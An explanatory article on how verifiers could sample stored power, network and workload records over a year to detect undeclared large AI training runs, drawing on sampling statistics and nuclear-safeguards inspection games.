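# Sampling time windows of data-center activity to detect undeclared AI training runs

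## What the verifier is looking for, and in which records

Several proposals for governing AI would limit the largest computations that produce new AI models or require companies to report them. Enforcing such rules requires a way to find unreported computations. An outside party, the verifier, checks whether a data center's operator (called the Prover in many papers) has declared its work truthfully and completely. The verifier wants to reach a conclusion about a long audit period, such as a year. It divides this period into windows lasting from a few seconds to a day and examines the records from some of them. How many it must examine depends first on how long an undeclared training run lasts and what traces it leaves.

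As of early December 2026, no law or international agreement in force appears to require audits of this kind. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It includes independent audits, but they are voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), and it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation. California's SB 53 is a binding transparency law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not have inspectors sample their power or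 network logs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the choices the state faces in implementing it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, which relies initially on the developer's own count.

### What a training run is, and how long it lasts

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The chips pass a batch of examples through the network, calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error, apply the changes and start on the next batch. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimates that a large run takes thousands or millions of these updates, over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of specialized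 chips. A run needs many chips because a large network does not fit in one chip's memory and because one chip would take too long. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, Shavit's figure for Nvidia's H100, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

The chips in a training run work in step, because each update needs results from all of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe how power draw therefore rises during heavy calculation and falls during communication, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, lacks this cycle because requests arrive irregularly and the serving software reshuffles its batch at every step. Large training runs also link thousands of chips through fast connections, while efficient inference needs only dozens to low hundreds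 in a group, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They warn that progress in distributed training, which spreads a run over loosely connected sites, may erode this difference in scale. For now the difference matters a good deal, because inference is a natural thing for a data center to declare. Kimpson and colleagues design their whole test around a facility that declares inference but trains instead.

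The duration of a run follows from a simple relation:

run time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a workload attains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that training commonly reaches about 50%, although utilization across AI chips in general ranges from below 1% to around 90%. We calculated the table for 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization, they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in total.

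| Total operations | Run time | One-hour windows in which the run is active | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 29 days | about 694 | 7.9% |
| 10²⁵ | about 2.9 days | about 69 | 0.79% |
| 10²⁴ | about 7 hours | about 7 | 0.08% |

The third column gives the run length, which is the number of windows in which the run is active. The upper two rows use regulatory thresholds. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European threshold is 10²⁵. A cluster of this size crosses the lower threshold in about three days.

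A run's duration changes in direct or inverse proportion to each quantity in the relation. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the run of 10²⁵ operations lasts 29 days. An operator can therefore choose a short run on much of a facility or a long run on a small part of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100 chips. At the same utilization, 100,000 of these chips would do the same work in just under nine days (own calculation).

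Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to describe thousands of chips working over multiple months, but they define large-scale computation by amount, as what thousands of chips could do in that time. Three thousand chips running for 90 days do the same amount of computation as 100,000 chips running for 2.7 days, so a verifier who looked only for activity lasting months would miss the shorter run.

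### Three kinds of record, and who controls them

A verifier can have more control over the electrical power record than over any other. Kimpson and colleagues propose a passive meter on a rack or on the facility's supply, taking about ten readings a second, which the verifier could clamp onto an input cable and secure against tampering. The verifier still needs to be let in, and inspectors have to make sure that the meters cover the entire supply. Power readings also contain little information, since they can show a periodic schedule but not its cause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that power alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling, and noted in April 2026 that no published study had quantified the false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues reported false-alarm rates in October, but from simulated power traces,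 so the objection is weaker but still stands.

Network traffic carries more information but is harder to reach. The most distinctive traffic in training is the exchange of updates between chips, which stays on the internal network. Traffic between the data center and the outside, such as dataset downloads and software updates, is modest and intermittent, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) rates it a weak signal at best. To record the exchange between chips, the verifier needs taps inside the data center, attached to the operator's equipment. The verifier may fear that these taps omit something, and the operator may fear that they could be used for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides vet, with close physical examination of a random sample of the devices.

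Cankaya and colleagues instead tap data crossing the facility's outer boundary. The operator keeps the full data, and the verifier receives only hashes, short digests that commit the operator to the content at the time it passes. These records help the verifier judge whether the results of hidden work could leave the facility, but they do not directly reveal the work.

Workload logs give the most detail about what is being computed, but the operator writes them. The least detailed are a cloud provider's metadata and billing records. At the most detailed, Scher and Thiergart describe a registry with the training data, settings, random seeds and intermediate copies of the weights, which is enough for another party to repeat the run. Chips could in principle log their own activity and sign the result. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in today's chips would withstand a determined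 state, because individual researchers on small budgets have broken comparable features from leading companies. They also estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Combining the records makes training easier to identify, at least when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using power, network bandwidth and measures of chip activity. Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced operator could defeat many such classifiers with a modest loss of efficiency. They propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code while the facility runs approved work. The inspector measures that work from outside and later checks only whether new measurements match.

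### Watching live, and sampling afterwards

Live observation covers only the time when an inspector or sensor is watching. An inspector who visits on Tuesday can't see what happened on Monday, and if a sensor discards each reading after evaluating it, nobody can examine the reading later. If a device instead stores records for the whole year, the verifier can choose which windows to open afterwards, when the operator can no longer change what happened in them.

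Some systems that write to disk still share a limit of live observation, because any data they don't log or analyze at the time is lost. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, and conclude that taps would need substantial random sampling, real-time processing, or both. In Shavit's proposal, a chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments but records nothing between copies. An inspector can still use a saved copy to identify the run after it has ended. Cankaya and colleagues' hashes instead cover all the traffic at the boundary, so the verifier can challenge any part of it later and at any pace.

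Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs until better analysis methods exist, which might deter an operator who knows that present techniques are unreliable. Privacy is a reason to keep records for less time, and for the prompts that users send to a model, the same paper suggests a storage period of perhaps days. A verifier who audits once a year can't check logs that were deleted after a week, so with short retention, either audits must be frequent or they will miss some of the records.

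### Why the verifier does not check everything

Storing these records costs little. A meter that takes ten four-byte readings a second produces a little over a gigabyte a year (own calculation). Network records take up far more space, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives to hold a year of outgoing data from a 100,000-chip inference cluster would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data center that size. They regard this as a pessimistic upper bound. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs around 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model.

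Checking the logs is the demanding step. The most thorough check is re-execution, which means running the declared work again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Shavit observes that a complete re-run takes as much computation as the original, so a verifier who repeated everything would need a second data center as large as the first. Changing how the records are stored does not avoid this computation. Cankaya and colleagues note that if one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would take a month of recomputation.

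Most of the work in checking power records is following up alarms, since running a detector over every window of the year takes little computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, the rate at which Kimpson and colleagues report their main results, a detector would raise about 1,050 false alarms a year at an honest facility, because a year has 105,120 five-minute windows (own calculation). Each alarm might call for questions or a closer look at the operator's code.

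Closer inspection exposes more secrets, which operators may mind more than the financial cost. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures the code and weights of an AI project will be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Checking fewer windows reduces the opportunities for a leak. Secure facilities that output little more than a pass or a fail would also reduce the exposure, but nobody has yet built one that rival states both trust.

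So the verifier checks only a sample of the windows, which takes a small fraction of the work but leaves a calculable chance of missing a run. Sampling is more likely to catch a run that fills many windows than one that fills few. Baker and colleagues similarly note that sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise, which is one of their reasons for confining verification to large-scale computing. A verifier can also add up all the declared work and check whether enough chip time remains for a hidden run.

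### A finished run leaves nothing missing

Sampling has a long history in arms control, and Shavit's precedent for inspecting AI chips is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The two cases differ in how much timing matters. An inspector who counts containers of nuclear material can come months after one is removed and still find it missing, unless someone has put it back.

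If an undeclared training run takes place in March and the chips then return to declared work, an inspector who counts them in November will find every one in its rack. The run produces a file of weights that is easy to store and copy. Cankaya and colleagues use one terabyte as an example of a model's size, which fits on an ordinary drive, and Shavit warns that anyone holding the weights can copy them undetectably. Staff may remember the run, but Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and staff interviews as separate means of verification. An auditor of technical records can find the run only if some device recorded it in March, the record survived until November, and nobody could alter it in between.

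## How many windows to audit in a year

Suppose a data center runs for 365 days and keeps a complete record of each one. The verifier treats each day as a window. At the end of the year, the verifier examines the records of enough randomly chosen days to have at least a 90% chance of catching an undeclared training run. Shavit uses the same 90% target for inspecting chips. We first assume that the records are genuine and that examining a day on which the run was active always reveals it. All figures without a named source are our own calculations.

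### The chance of missing every active day

Call the number of windows in the audit period N, the run length d and the number of windows examined n. If the run lasted 30 days, a randomly chosen day has a chance of 30/365, or 8.2%, of being an active one, and a 91.8% chance of being quiet. If the verifier draws again from all 365 days, the chance that both days are quiet is 0.918 × 0.918, or 84%. Each further draw multiplies the result by 0.918 again, so after n draws:

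miss probability = (1 − d/N)^n

The verifier wants this to be 10% or less. Taking logarithms gives the number of windows:

n ≥ ln(1 − target) ÷ ln(1 − d/N)

For the 30-day run, this is −2.303 ÷ −0.0858, or 26.8, which the verifier rounds up to 27. Shavit applies the same expression to chips, replacing the share of days with the share of chips used in the run.

A real verifier would not examine the same day twice. If the first day turns out to be quiet, 364 days remain, of which 334 are quiet, and the next draw is slightly more likely to find the run. The exact miss probability is a product of n such fractions:

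miss probability = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

For the 30-day run, 26 factors bring it down to 9.9%, so the verifier saves one window.

| Run length | Share of the year | Windows for 90%, simple formula | Windows for 90%, exact | Windows for 95%, simple formula | Windows for 95%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.9% | 119 | 102 | 155 | 127 |
| 30 days | 8.2% | 27 | 26 | 35 | 34 |
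| 90 days | 24.7% | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

The two formulas differ most for the 7-day run, because the verifier audits so much of the year. After 100 quiet days, the seven active days make up 2.6% of the remaining days, up from 1.9% at the start. For a one-day run the simple formula fails, giving 840 windows in a year of 365, while the exact answer is 329. With either formula, raising the target from 90% to 95% requires up to about 30% more windows. By the simple formula, a 99% target requires 54 windows for the 30-day run, twice as many as a 90% target.

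Nuclear inspectors have used this arithmetic for decades. A statistical manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1982) shows how to choose a sample size that gives an inspector the desired probability of finding at least one falsified item. One such item counts as detection, which keeps the inspection as small as possible. In the manual's example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each. Someone diverting 1,500 kg would have to falsify at least 75 containers, and an inspector who checks 470, under 4% of the stock, has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

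Solving the exact formula for n takes trial and error, so the manual also provides a shortcut:

n ≈ ½ × (1 − β^(1/d)) × (2N − d + 1)

Here β is the miss probability the inspector accepts. The shortcut, rounded up, gives all six exact counts in the table. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* confirms that the agency still measures an inspection plan by the probability of finding at least one defective item, and that the agency's sample-size formula approximates the exact one.

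A run of 30 days or more would escape at most one in ten audits that open 27 days. Finding nothing in such an audit doesn't make the operator 90% likely to be honest, since that also depends on how likely a violation was in the first place. A 7-day run would escape nearly six in ten such audits. Plant-health inspectors face the same limit when they open a few crates of a shipment. NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, warns in its guidance that sampling can never prove a pest absent, only show with a known confidence that the infestation is below a stated level.

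### The share of the year counts, not the size of the window

If the verifier cuts the year into hours, N rises to 8,760 and the 30-day run fills 720 windows. The ratio d/N is still 8.2%, so the simple formula gives 27 windows, as it does for five-minute windows. But 27 five-minute windows cover only 2.25 hours of records, compared with 648 hours for 27 day-long windows.

For the 7-day run, the exact number of windows to audit rises from 102 to 119 when the windows shrink from a day to an hour. A year has so many one-hour windows that excluding those already checked barely changes the chance that the next one falls within the run, so never drawing the same window twice no longer reduces the count. The verifier still examines far less, about five days of records instead of 102.

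This works only if a short window is as revealing as a long one. If a training run's power draw cycles once a second, a five-minute window contains about 300 cycles, but a half-second window doesn't contain one full cycle. When shorter windows are less revealing, the verifier has to open more of them. Long windows also help with brief runs, because a seven-hour run within a single day makes the whole day an active window, provided that the examination can pick out those seven hours.

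The table shows how many one-hour windows to audit for the 100,000-chip cluster whose run times we calculated earlier. It uses the exact formula and assumes a perfect detector.

| Size of the run | Active hours in the year | One-hour windows for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 694 | 28 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 69 | 287 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 | 2,455 |

Detecting a run one-tenth the size takes roughly ten times as many windows. In the last row of the table, the verifier would audit windows covering more than a quarter of the year.

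Smaller windows don't by themselves raise the chance of detection, though a result in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can make it look as though they do. The paper describes a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to train a model and want to check the work. The system divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps, and the customer later has a random selection re-executed. If the provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10, the chance of catching it is about 65%, by the formula above with blocks in place of days. In another case, the provider alters a tenth of a model's weights at a single step and the customer checks half of all blocks. The chance of detection is 50%, and it rises to about 75% when each block covers half as many layers.

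Smaller blocks improve detection when the checked fraction is held fixed. Halving the block size doubles the number of blocks, so checking half of them takes twice as many draws, and the alteration touches two blocks instead of one. A verifier who can check a fixed number of hours of records therefore gains from splitting those hours into smaller windows scattered over the year. If the main burden is instead the questions to the operator and the risk of exposing secrets that come with each request, the number of windows is the better measure of that burden, and making them smaller does not reduce it.

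### Imperfect detectors

Real detectors overlook some active windows. Write q for the window sensitivity, the chance that examining an active window reveals the run. A random draw now succeeds only if it lands on an active window and the detector works there, which has a probability of q × d/N. The miss probability becomes:

miss probability = (1 − q × d/N)^n

If the detector's sensitivity q is 0.95, the verifier needs to audit 29 windows for the 30-day run instead of 27. If q is 0.5, it needs 55. When the run takes up a small share of the year, the verifier can estimate the number of windows by dividing 2.3 by the product of q and that share. For a 95% target, 3.0 replaces 2.3. Halving the detector's sensitivity therefore adds about as many windows as halving the run's length, and the verifier can compensate for either if it is able to audit more of the year.

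### Damaged records

The analysis so far assumes that the verifier reads genuine records, but an operator with something to hide has a reason to falsify them. The IAEA safeguards glossary lists falsified records and tampering with surveillance equipment among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. According to the glossary, this concealment may begin before any material is removed and continue for a long time.

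Let m be the share of the run's windows whose records the operator altered, and r the chance that examining an altered window exposes the alteration. When the verifier lands on an active window, its record is intact with probability 1 − m, and the detector then reveals the run with probability q. Otherwise the record is an altered one, and the verifier can only hope to notice the alteration. The effective sensitivity is the weighted average:

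q_eff = (1 − m) × q + m × r

It replaces q in the miss formula. The table gives the results for the 30-day run with q = 0.95 and a 90% target.

| Share of the run's windows altered (m) | Chance of noticing an alteration (r) | Effective sensitivity | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.95 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 103 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 279 |
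| 1 | 0 | 0 | no number suffices |

These counts come from the simple formula, which overestimates the number of windows needed when the verifier audits a large share of the year. If no window is drawn twice, the count of 103 falls to about 93.

In the row with 103 windows, a perfect detector (raising q from 0.95 to 1) would save only four windows, while raising the chance of noticing an alteration from 0.1 to 0.5 would save 56. If the operator has altered every relevant record and the changes can't be detected, the verifier may audit all 365 days with a perfect detector and still find nothing. A verifier who doubts the records would therefore do better to spend on seals, tamper-evident meters and a second source to check the records against before improving the detector.

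A commitment (a hash handed over at the time of the activity) brings r close to 1 for changes made afterwards, because the altered record no longer matches the hash. It does not help detect a record that was already false when the operator made it. Jin and colleagues' system checks for these problems separately. It compares hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the stored data, then re-executes the computation to test whether it is the one the provider declared. A power record can't be checked by re-execution, so the verifier has to rely on having controlled the meter.

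Missing records fit the same formula. If the verifier treats every unexplained gap as a finding, a deleted window counts as a detection, and r is 1. If the verifier accepts gaps as ordinary equipment failures, r is 0. Gaps that fall at random do little harm, because losing 5% of the year's records removes an average of a day and a half from the record of a 30-day run. Gaps that coincide with a violation are more dangerous. In the invented year, 5% of the records is 18 days, which could cover an entire 7-day run. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) examined an air-pollution monitor in Jersey City and found that its sampling rate dropped by 33% on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas.

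### Random days, or one day from every interval

Days drawn at random from the whole year tend to cluster. Three may fall in one week in May and none in August. The verifier can avoid this by dividing the year into equal intervals and drawing one random day from each.

Suppose the intervals and the run are both 30 days long. With simple random sampling, the same dozen windows would miss the run with a probability of 36%. (For runs much shorter than the year, one window per run length gives a miss probability of about 1/e, or 37%.) Suppose instead that auditors pick one day at random from each interval, and the run begins halfway through an interval. The run then covers the second half of that interval and the first half of the next. The window in each of these two intervals has an even chance of missing the run, so both miss it with a probability of ½ × ½, or 25%.

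The operator's best choice is to start the run halfway through an interval. If the run starts after a fraction x of an interval has passed, the window in that interval misses it with probability x and the window in the next misses it with probability 1 − x. The probability that both miss it is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 25%. If the run starts on the first day of an interval, the verifier is certain to catch it. Averaged over all starting days, the miss probability is about 17%.

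Shorter intervals do better still. A continuous 30-day run always contains at least one complete 15-day interval, so auditing one window in every interval guarantees that at least one window lands on an active day. This takes 25 windows a year, fewer than the 26 that simple random sampling needs for only a 90% chance of detection. If sensitivity is 0.95 instead of 1, the worst-case chance of detection is still over 98%.

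Detection is no longer certain if the run pauses. An operator could spread 30 active days evenly over the year, a little more than one in each 15-day interval, and the 25 windows would then miss all of them with a probability of about 12%. That is roughly what the simple formula gives for 25 windows. It is also the highest miss probability possible with equal intervals, because the product of the separate miss probabilities is largest when the active days are spread evenly. Interval sampling therefore does no worse than the simple formula against a run that keeps pausing, and much better against one that doesn't.

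The IAEA's manual uses the same multiplication for a plant with seven separate stocks of material. In one example, a diverter takes 1,500 kg from five of the stocks at once. The inspector's chance of missing the theft is up to 85% for a single stock, but only 4.4% for all five.

### Why a predictable schedule fails

The formulas hold only if the operator cannot predict the sample, however many windows it includes. For example, auditing 61 random days a year would catch a 30-day run with a probability of 99.5%. Auditing every sixth day would also give 61 windows and be simpler to organize, but an operator who knew the schedule could pause the run on those days and reduce the probability to zero.

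US air-quality monitoring shows what can happen when sampling times are predictable. Many monitors measure one day in six, on a known schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the other days, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. This was because pollution dropped briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the drop.

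Years later, the US Environmental Protection Agency was still posting the schedule on its website, according to its inspector general's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). At sites that measure one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on the days in between. Among the sites where the air was worse on those days, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if those days had counted. The inspector general did not find deliberate evasion at any site, but still recommended restricting who receives the schedule, which the agency has since done, and regularly screening the monitors against other measurements.

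With stored records, the verifier can keep the sample unpredictable by drawing it after the operator has committed to every record. If the operator learned the sample first, it would have to falsify only the few dozen windows that will be examined. Jin and colleagues prefer an audit that starts only once the provider has submitted all its commitments. They also allow checks during training, although a provider who sees early checks can learn how often they come and where they tend to fall. In both cases, the provider must commit to a block before it knows whether the customer will check it. Similarly, Shavit's chips save copies of the weights at random moments so that the operator cannot prepare the memory beforehand.

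Interval sampling has a weakness when inspectors visit in person. After a visit on the third of the month, the operator knows that nobody will return until the next interval begins. This problem doesn't arise when a verifier opens stored records after the year has ended, because the operator learns which dates were chosen too late to act on them. For live visits, the best dates depend on how the operator will respond, and the IAEA's manual treats inspections as a game in which each side plans against the other's best move.

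### Catching a run before it ends

An end-of-year audit may find a training run that ended in March, but by then copies of the weights could be anywhere. To stop a run, the verifier must examine windows while it is still going on. The IAEA includes time in its performance targets for this reason. Its glossary gives the example of a required probability of detecting a diversion within a set period. The time available for detection determines how often inspectors must visit.

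Suppose checks come at random moments, at a steady average rate per day, with no fixed intervals. In each short stretch of time the chance of a successful check is the rate times q times the length of the stretch. Multiplying the chances of failure over all the stretches gives an exponential:

chance of catching the run within a given time = 1 − e^(−rate × q × time)

Shavit uses a formula of the same form for the chance that a chip has saved at least one copy of the weights. Because checks are equally likely at any moment, an operator who has just been checked learns nothing about when the next check will come.

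With 27 checks a year and perfect sensitivity, the verifier has an 89% chance of catching a 30-day run before it ends and a 67% chance of catching it in the first 15 days. The chance of catching a 7-day run before it ends is 40%. To have a 90% chance of catching a run within its first ten days, the verifier needs about 84 checks a year.

The time in the formula ends when the result is needed, so any delay in analysis must be subtracted from it. If each check takes five days to process, the chance of stopping the 30-day run falls from 89% to 84%. For the 7-day run, only the first two days can be checked in time, and the chance falls from 40% to 14%. Against short runs, a verifier may gain more from faster analysis than from more frequent checks.

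### How false alarms add up

Auditing more windows also raises the chance of wrongly putting an honest operator under suspicion. If each window has a 1% false-alarm rate and false alarms are independent, an honest facility audited on n windows in a year has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of at least one false alarm. That chance is 24% in the 30-day case, with 27 windows, and 70% in the 7-day case, with 119.

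How strongly an alarm indicates a violation depends on how common violations are. Suppose one facility in twenty conducts a 30-day undeclared run, and the verifier examines 27 windows at every facility with a detector that never misses a run active during a window. An alarm goes off at about 92% of the violators and 24% of the honest facilities. Because honest facilities far outnumber violators, only about one in six facilities with an alarm has a hidden run.

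One remedy is a stricter detector. Keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% over 27 windows requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.19% per window, which will usually make the detector less sensitive. Another is to require more than one flagged window before accusing the operator, which means giving up the nuclear inspectors' single-item rule. If the verifier requires two, it needs 46 windows instead of 27 to catch the 30-day run with 90% probability, but the chance of wrongly accusing an honest operator falls from 24% to 8%. Examining each flagged window more closely could achieve the same result with fewer windows, if the operator allows it.

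A detector that runs continuously can look for flags that come close together. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a study of the electric current that feeds individual processors, describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive windows. If each window had a 1% chance of a false flag, independent of the others, a given group of five would meet that condition about once in 100,000 times. The study reports false alarms per monitored hour and the fraction of time the monitor spends in alarm, which are more useful than a rate per window for estimating an inspector's workload. Kimpson and colleagues likewise set a false-alarm rate for an entire day of observation when they combine many windows into one decision.

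### When misses are not independent

All these formulas multiply the miss probabilities, which requires the misses to be independent. Choosing windows at random meets part of this requirement, since finding a quiet day in March barely changes the chance that the next draw lands on an active one. But it doesn't make the detector's errors independent. If a detector misses a run on Monday because of how that run uses its chips, it will probably miss it on Thursday too. Kimpson and colleagues note that the windows of one run in their simulations are not independent draws.

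If a detector with an average sensitivity of 0.5 has a 50% chance of detecting the run in every active window of every run, auditing 55 windows catches the 30-day run with 90% probability. But if it detects half of all runs in every window and the other half in none, it catches at most half of the runs, even if the verifier audits the whole year. Both detectors would score 50% on a test that measures only the share of windows detected.

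Even a good detector has this problem. Suppose one run in twenty is invisible to the detector and the rest are always visible, so its average sensitivity is 0.95. The 29 windows that seemed sufficient for a 30-day run then have an 87% chance of catching it. Reaching 90% takes 35 windows, and no number of windows can raise the chance above 95%. To find the remaining runs, the verifier needs a different kind of record, one that contains traces of whatever hides them from the detector.

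False alarms can cluster in the same way. If an honest facility has a routine job that cycles like training, the detector may flag it every time it runs, making three flags in five windows as likely as one. The yearly chance of a false alarm across all honest facilities may be lower than the 24% calculated above, but the verifier will repeatedly suspect the same few operators until it learns what their routine work looks like.

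## Unannounced inspections at nuclear plants

A verifier with stored records can examine 27 windows scattered over a year. But nuclear inspectors come in person and may make only one or two unannounced visits to a plant between annual inventories, so the choice of dates matters a lot. Since the 1980s, a few mathematicians have analyzed this choice as a game between the inspector and the plant's operator. We converted the figures to days ourselves, using a 365-day year.

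### Why a violation must come to light early

*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a report for the European Commission, describes how the IAEA shares the work of inspecting nuclear plants with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Once a year, inspectors take a full physical inventory of a plant's nuclear material. If some is missing, they find out then, possibly a year after someone took it. Between inventories, they make interim inspections, which use quick checks such as whether seals are intact and whether the equipment matches the plant's registered design.

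A state could turn diverted material into bomb parts in much less than a year. The IAEA calls the time this takes the conversion time. In the 1980s, safeguards planners set detection times of 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and three months for spent reactor fuel. The standard safeguards agreement also aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Practice has since changed, and the IAEA says the 2022 edition of its glossary reflects a greater emphasis on the state as a whole, but the reason for wanting early detection is the same.

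Avenhaus and Krieger mostly prefer to measure the delay from the start of a violation to its detection, rather than treat the inspector as winning if detection comes before a deadline and losing otherwise. They argue that other states may take weeks or months to respond, much longer than the conversion time, so detection by the deadline doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop the state from building a bomb. Measuring the delay also avoids putting a value on a state's gains and losses, which nobody had estimated.

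### One inspection in a year

Let the year run from 0 to 1. The operator starts a violation at time v, and the inspector comes once, at time s. If the inspector comes after v, the detection delay is s − v. If the inspector comes before v, the violation continues until the year-end inventory, and the delay is 1 − v. The operator wants a long delay, the inspector wants a short one, and each has to choose a time without knowing the other's choice.

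Suppose the inspector always visits at the midpoint of the year. An operator who starts on the first day goes undetected for half a year, and so does one who starts just after the visit, because the next check is the inventory at the end of the year. Choosing the visit date uniformly at random from the whole year does not help, because an operator who starts on the first day still goes undetected for half a year on average.

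Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, found the random policy that makes the operator's best expected delay as short as possible. For one inspection, the date has this probability density:

density = 1/(1 − s), for s between 0 and 1 − 1/e

The density must make the operator indifferent between starting now and waiting a little. Waiting for a short time dv shortens the delay by dv. But with probability density × dv, the inspection takes place during that wait, leaving the operator the rest of the year, 1 − v, free of inspections. The loss and the gain are equal when density × (1 − v) = 1.

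The chance that the inspection has taken place by time v is −ln(1 − v). This reaches 1 at v = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, which is therefore the last possible date for the inspection.

The expected delay for a violation that starts at v, before that last date, has two parts:

- The inspector has already been. This contributes the probability times the delay, −ln(1 − v) × (1 − v).
- The inspector is still to come. This contributes the integral of (s − v)/(1 − s) from v to 1 − 1/e. Since (s − v)/(1 − s) equals (1 − v)/(1 − s) − 1, the integral comes to 1/e + (1 − v) × ln(1 − v).

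The logarithms cancel, so the expected time to detection is 1/e of a year, or about 0.368, for every start time v up to 0.632. No interim inspection follows a violation that starts later, but the year-end inventory detects it after 1 − v, which is less than 1/e. The operator can therefore expect a violation to go undetected for at most 134 days, compared with 182 days under a fixed midyear inspection.

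The inspector can't get the expected delay below 1/e. If the operator starts at once with probability 1/e, and otherwise picks a start so that the chance of having begun by v is (1/e)/(1 − v), every inspection date up to 0.632 gives an expected delay of exactly 1/e, and later dates give more. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) obtain the same two distributions in the error-free case of a broader model and note that they agree with Diamond's.

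The policy is easy to carry out. The inspector draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits when a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year has passed. A draw of 0.5 gives day 144, and the latest possible date is day 231, in mid-August.

In practice, inspectors may have to choose from a few fixed dates. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, calculated the expected delay for a single inspection on one of N evenly spaced dates. The delay is 0.458 of the year with three dates, 0.410 with seven and 0.371 with a hundred, and it approaches 1/e as the number of dates grows. Inspectors can therefore get most of the benefit of unannounced inspections without being free to choose any date.

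### An operator who waits for the visit

Diamond assumes that the operator can't observe inspections, but a plant's staff will usually notice an inspector at the gate. An operator who knows that only one visit is due can wait for it and start the violation as soon as the inspector leaves. Against Diamond's dates, this gives an expected delay of 0.632 of the year, or 231 days (own calculation). Those dates are then worse than a visit at midyear, although they were the best choice against an operator who couldn't see the visit.

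Avenhaus and Krieger therefore solve a second set of games, in which the inspector fixes all the dates in advance and the operator decides after each visit whether to start. Write k for the number of interim inspections and q for the sensitivity of each, the chance that it reveals a violation already under way. Their results for one, two and three inspections all fit one formula:

expected delay = 1/(1 + k × q)

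With perfect inspections, the best dates divide the year into equal parts. A single inspection should take place at the midpoint, and two should take place one third and two thirds of the way through the year. With imperfect inspections, the best dates are earlier. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a single inspection should take place a third of the way through the year.

The inspector may even announce these dates. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that this is an odd recommendation for a study of unannounced inspections. They still recommend it to authorities that can't agree on which assumptions hold, because delays are longest when the operator reacts, and planning for that case is the safe choice. In the single-visit game, a random date with the same average does equally well. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, by Ball and Knoepfle (2023), models an employer who checks whether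 an employee is working. In that model, predictable, periodic inspections are best if work mainly brings breakthroughs sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns.

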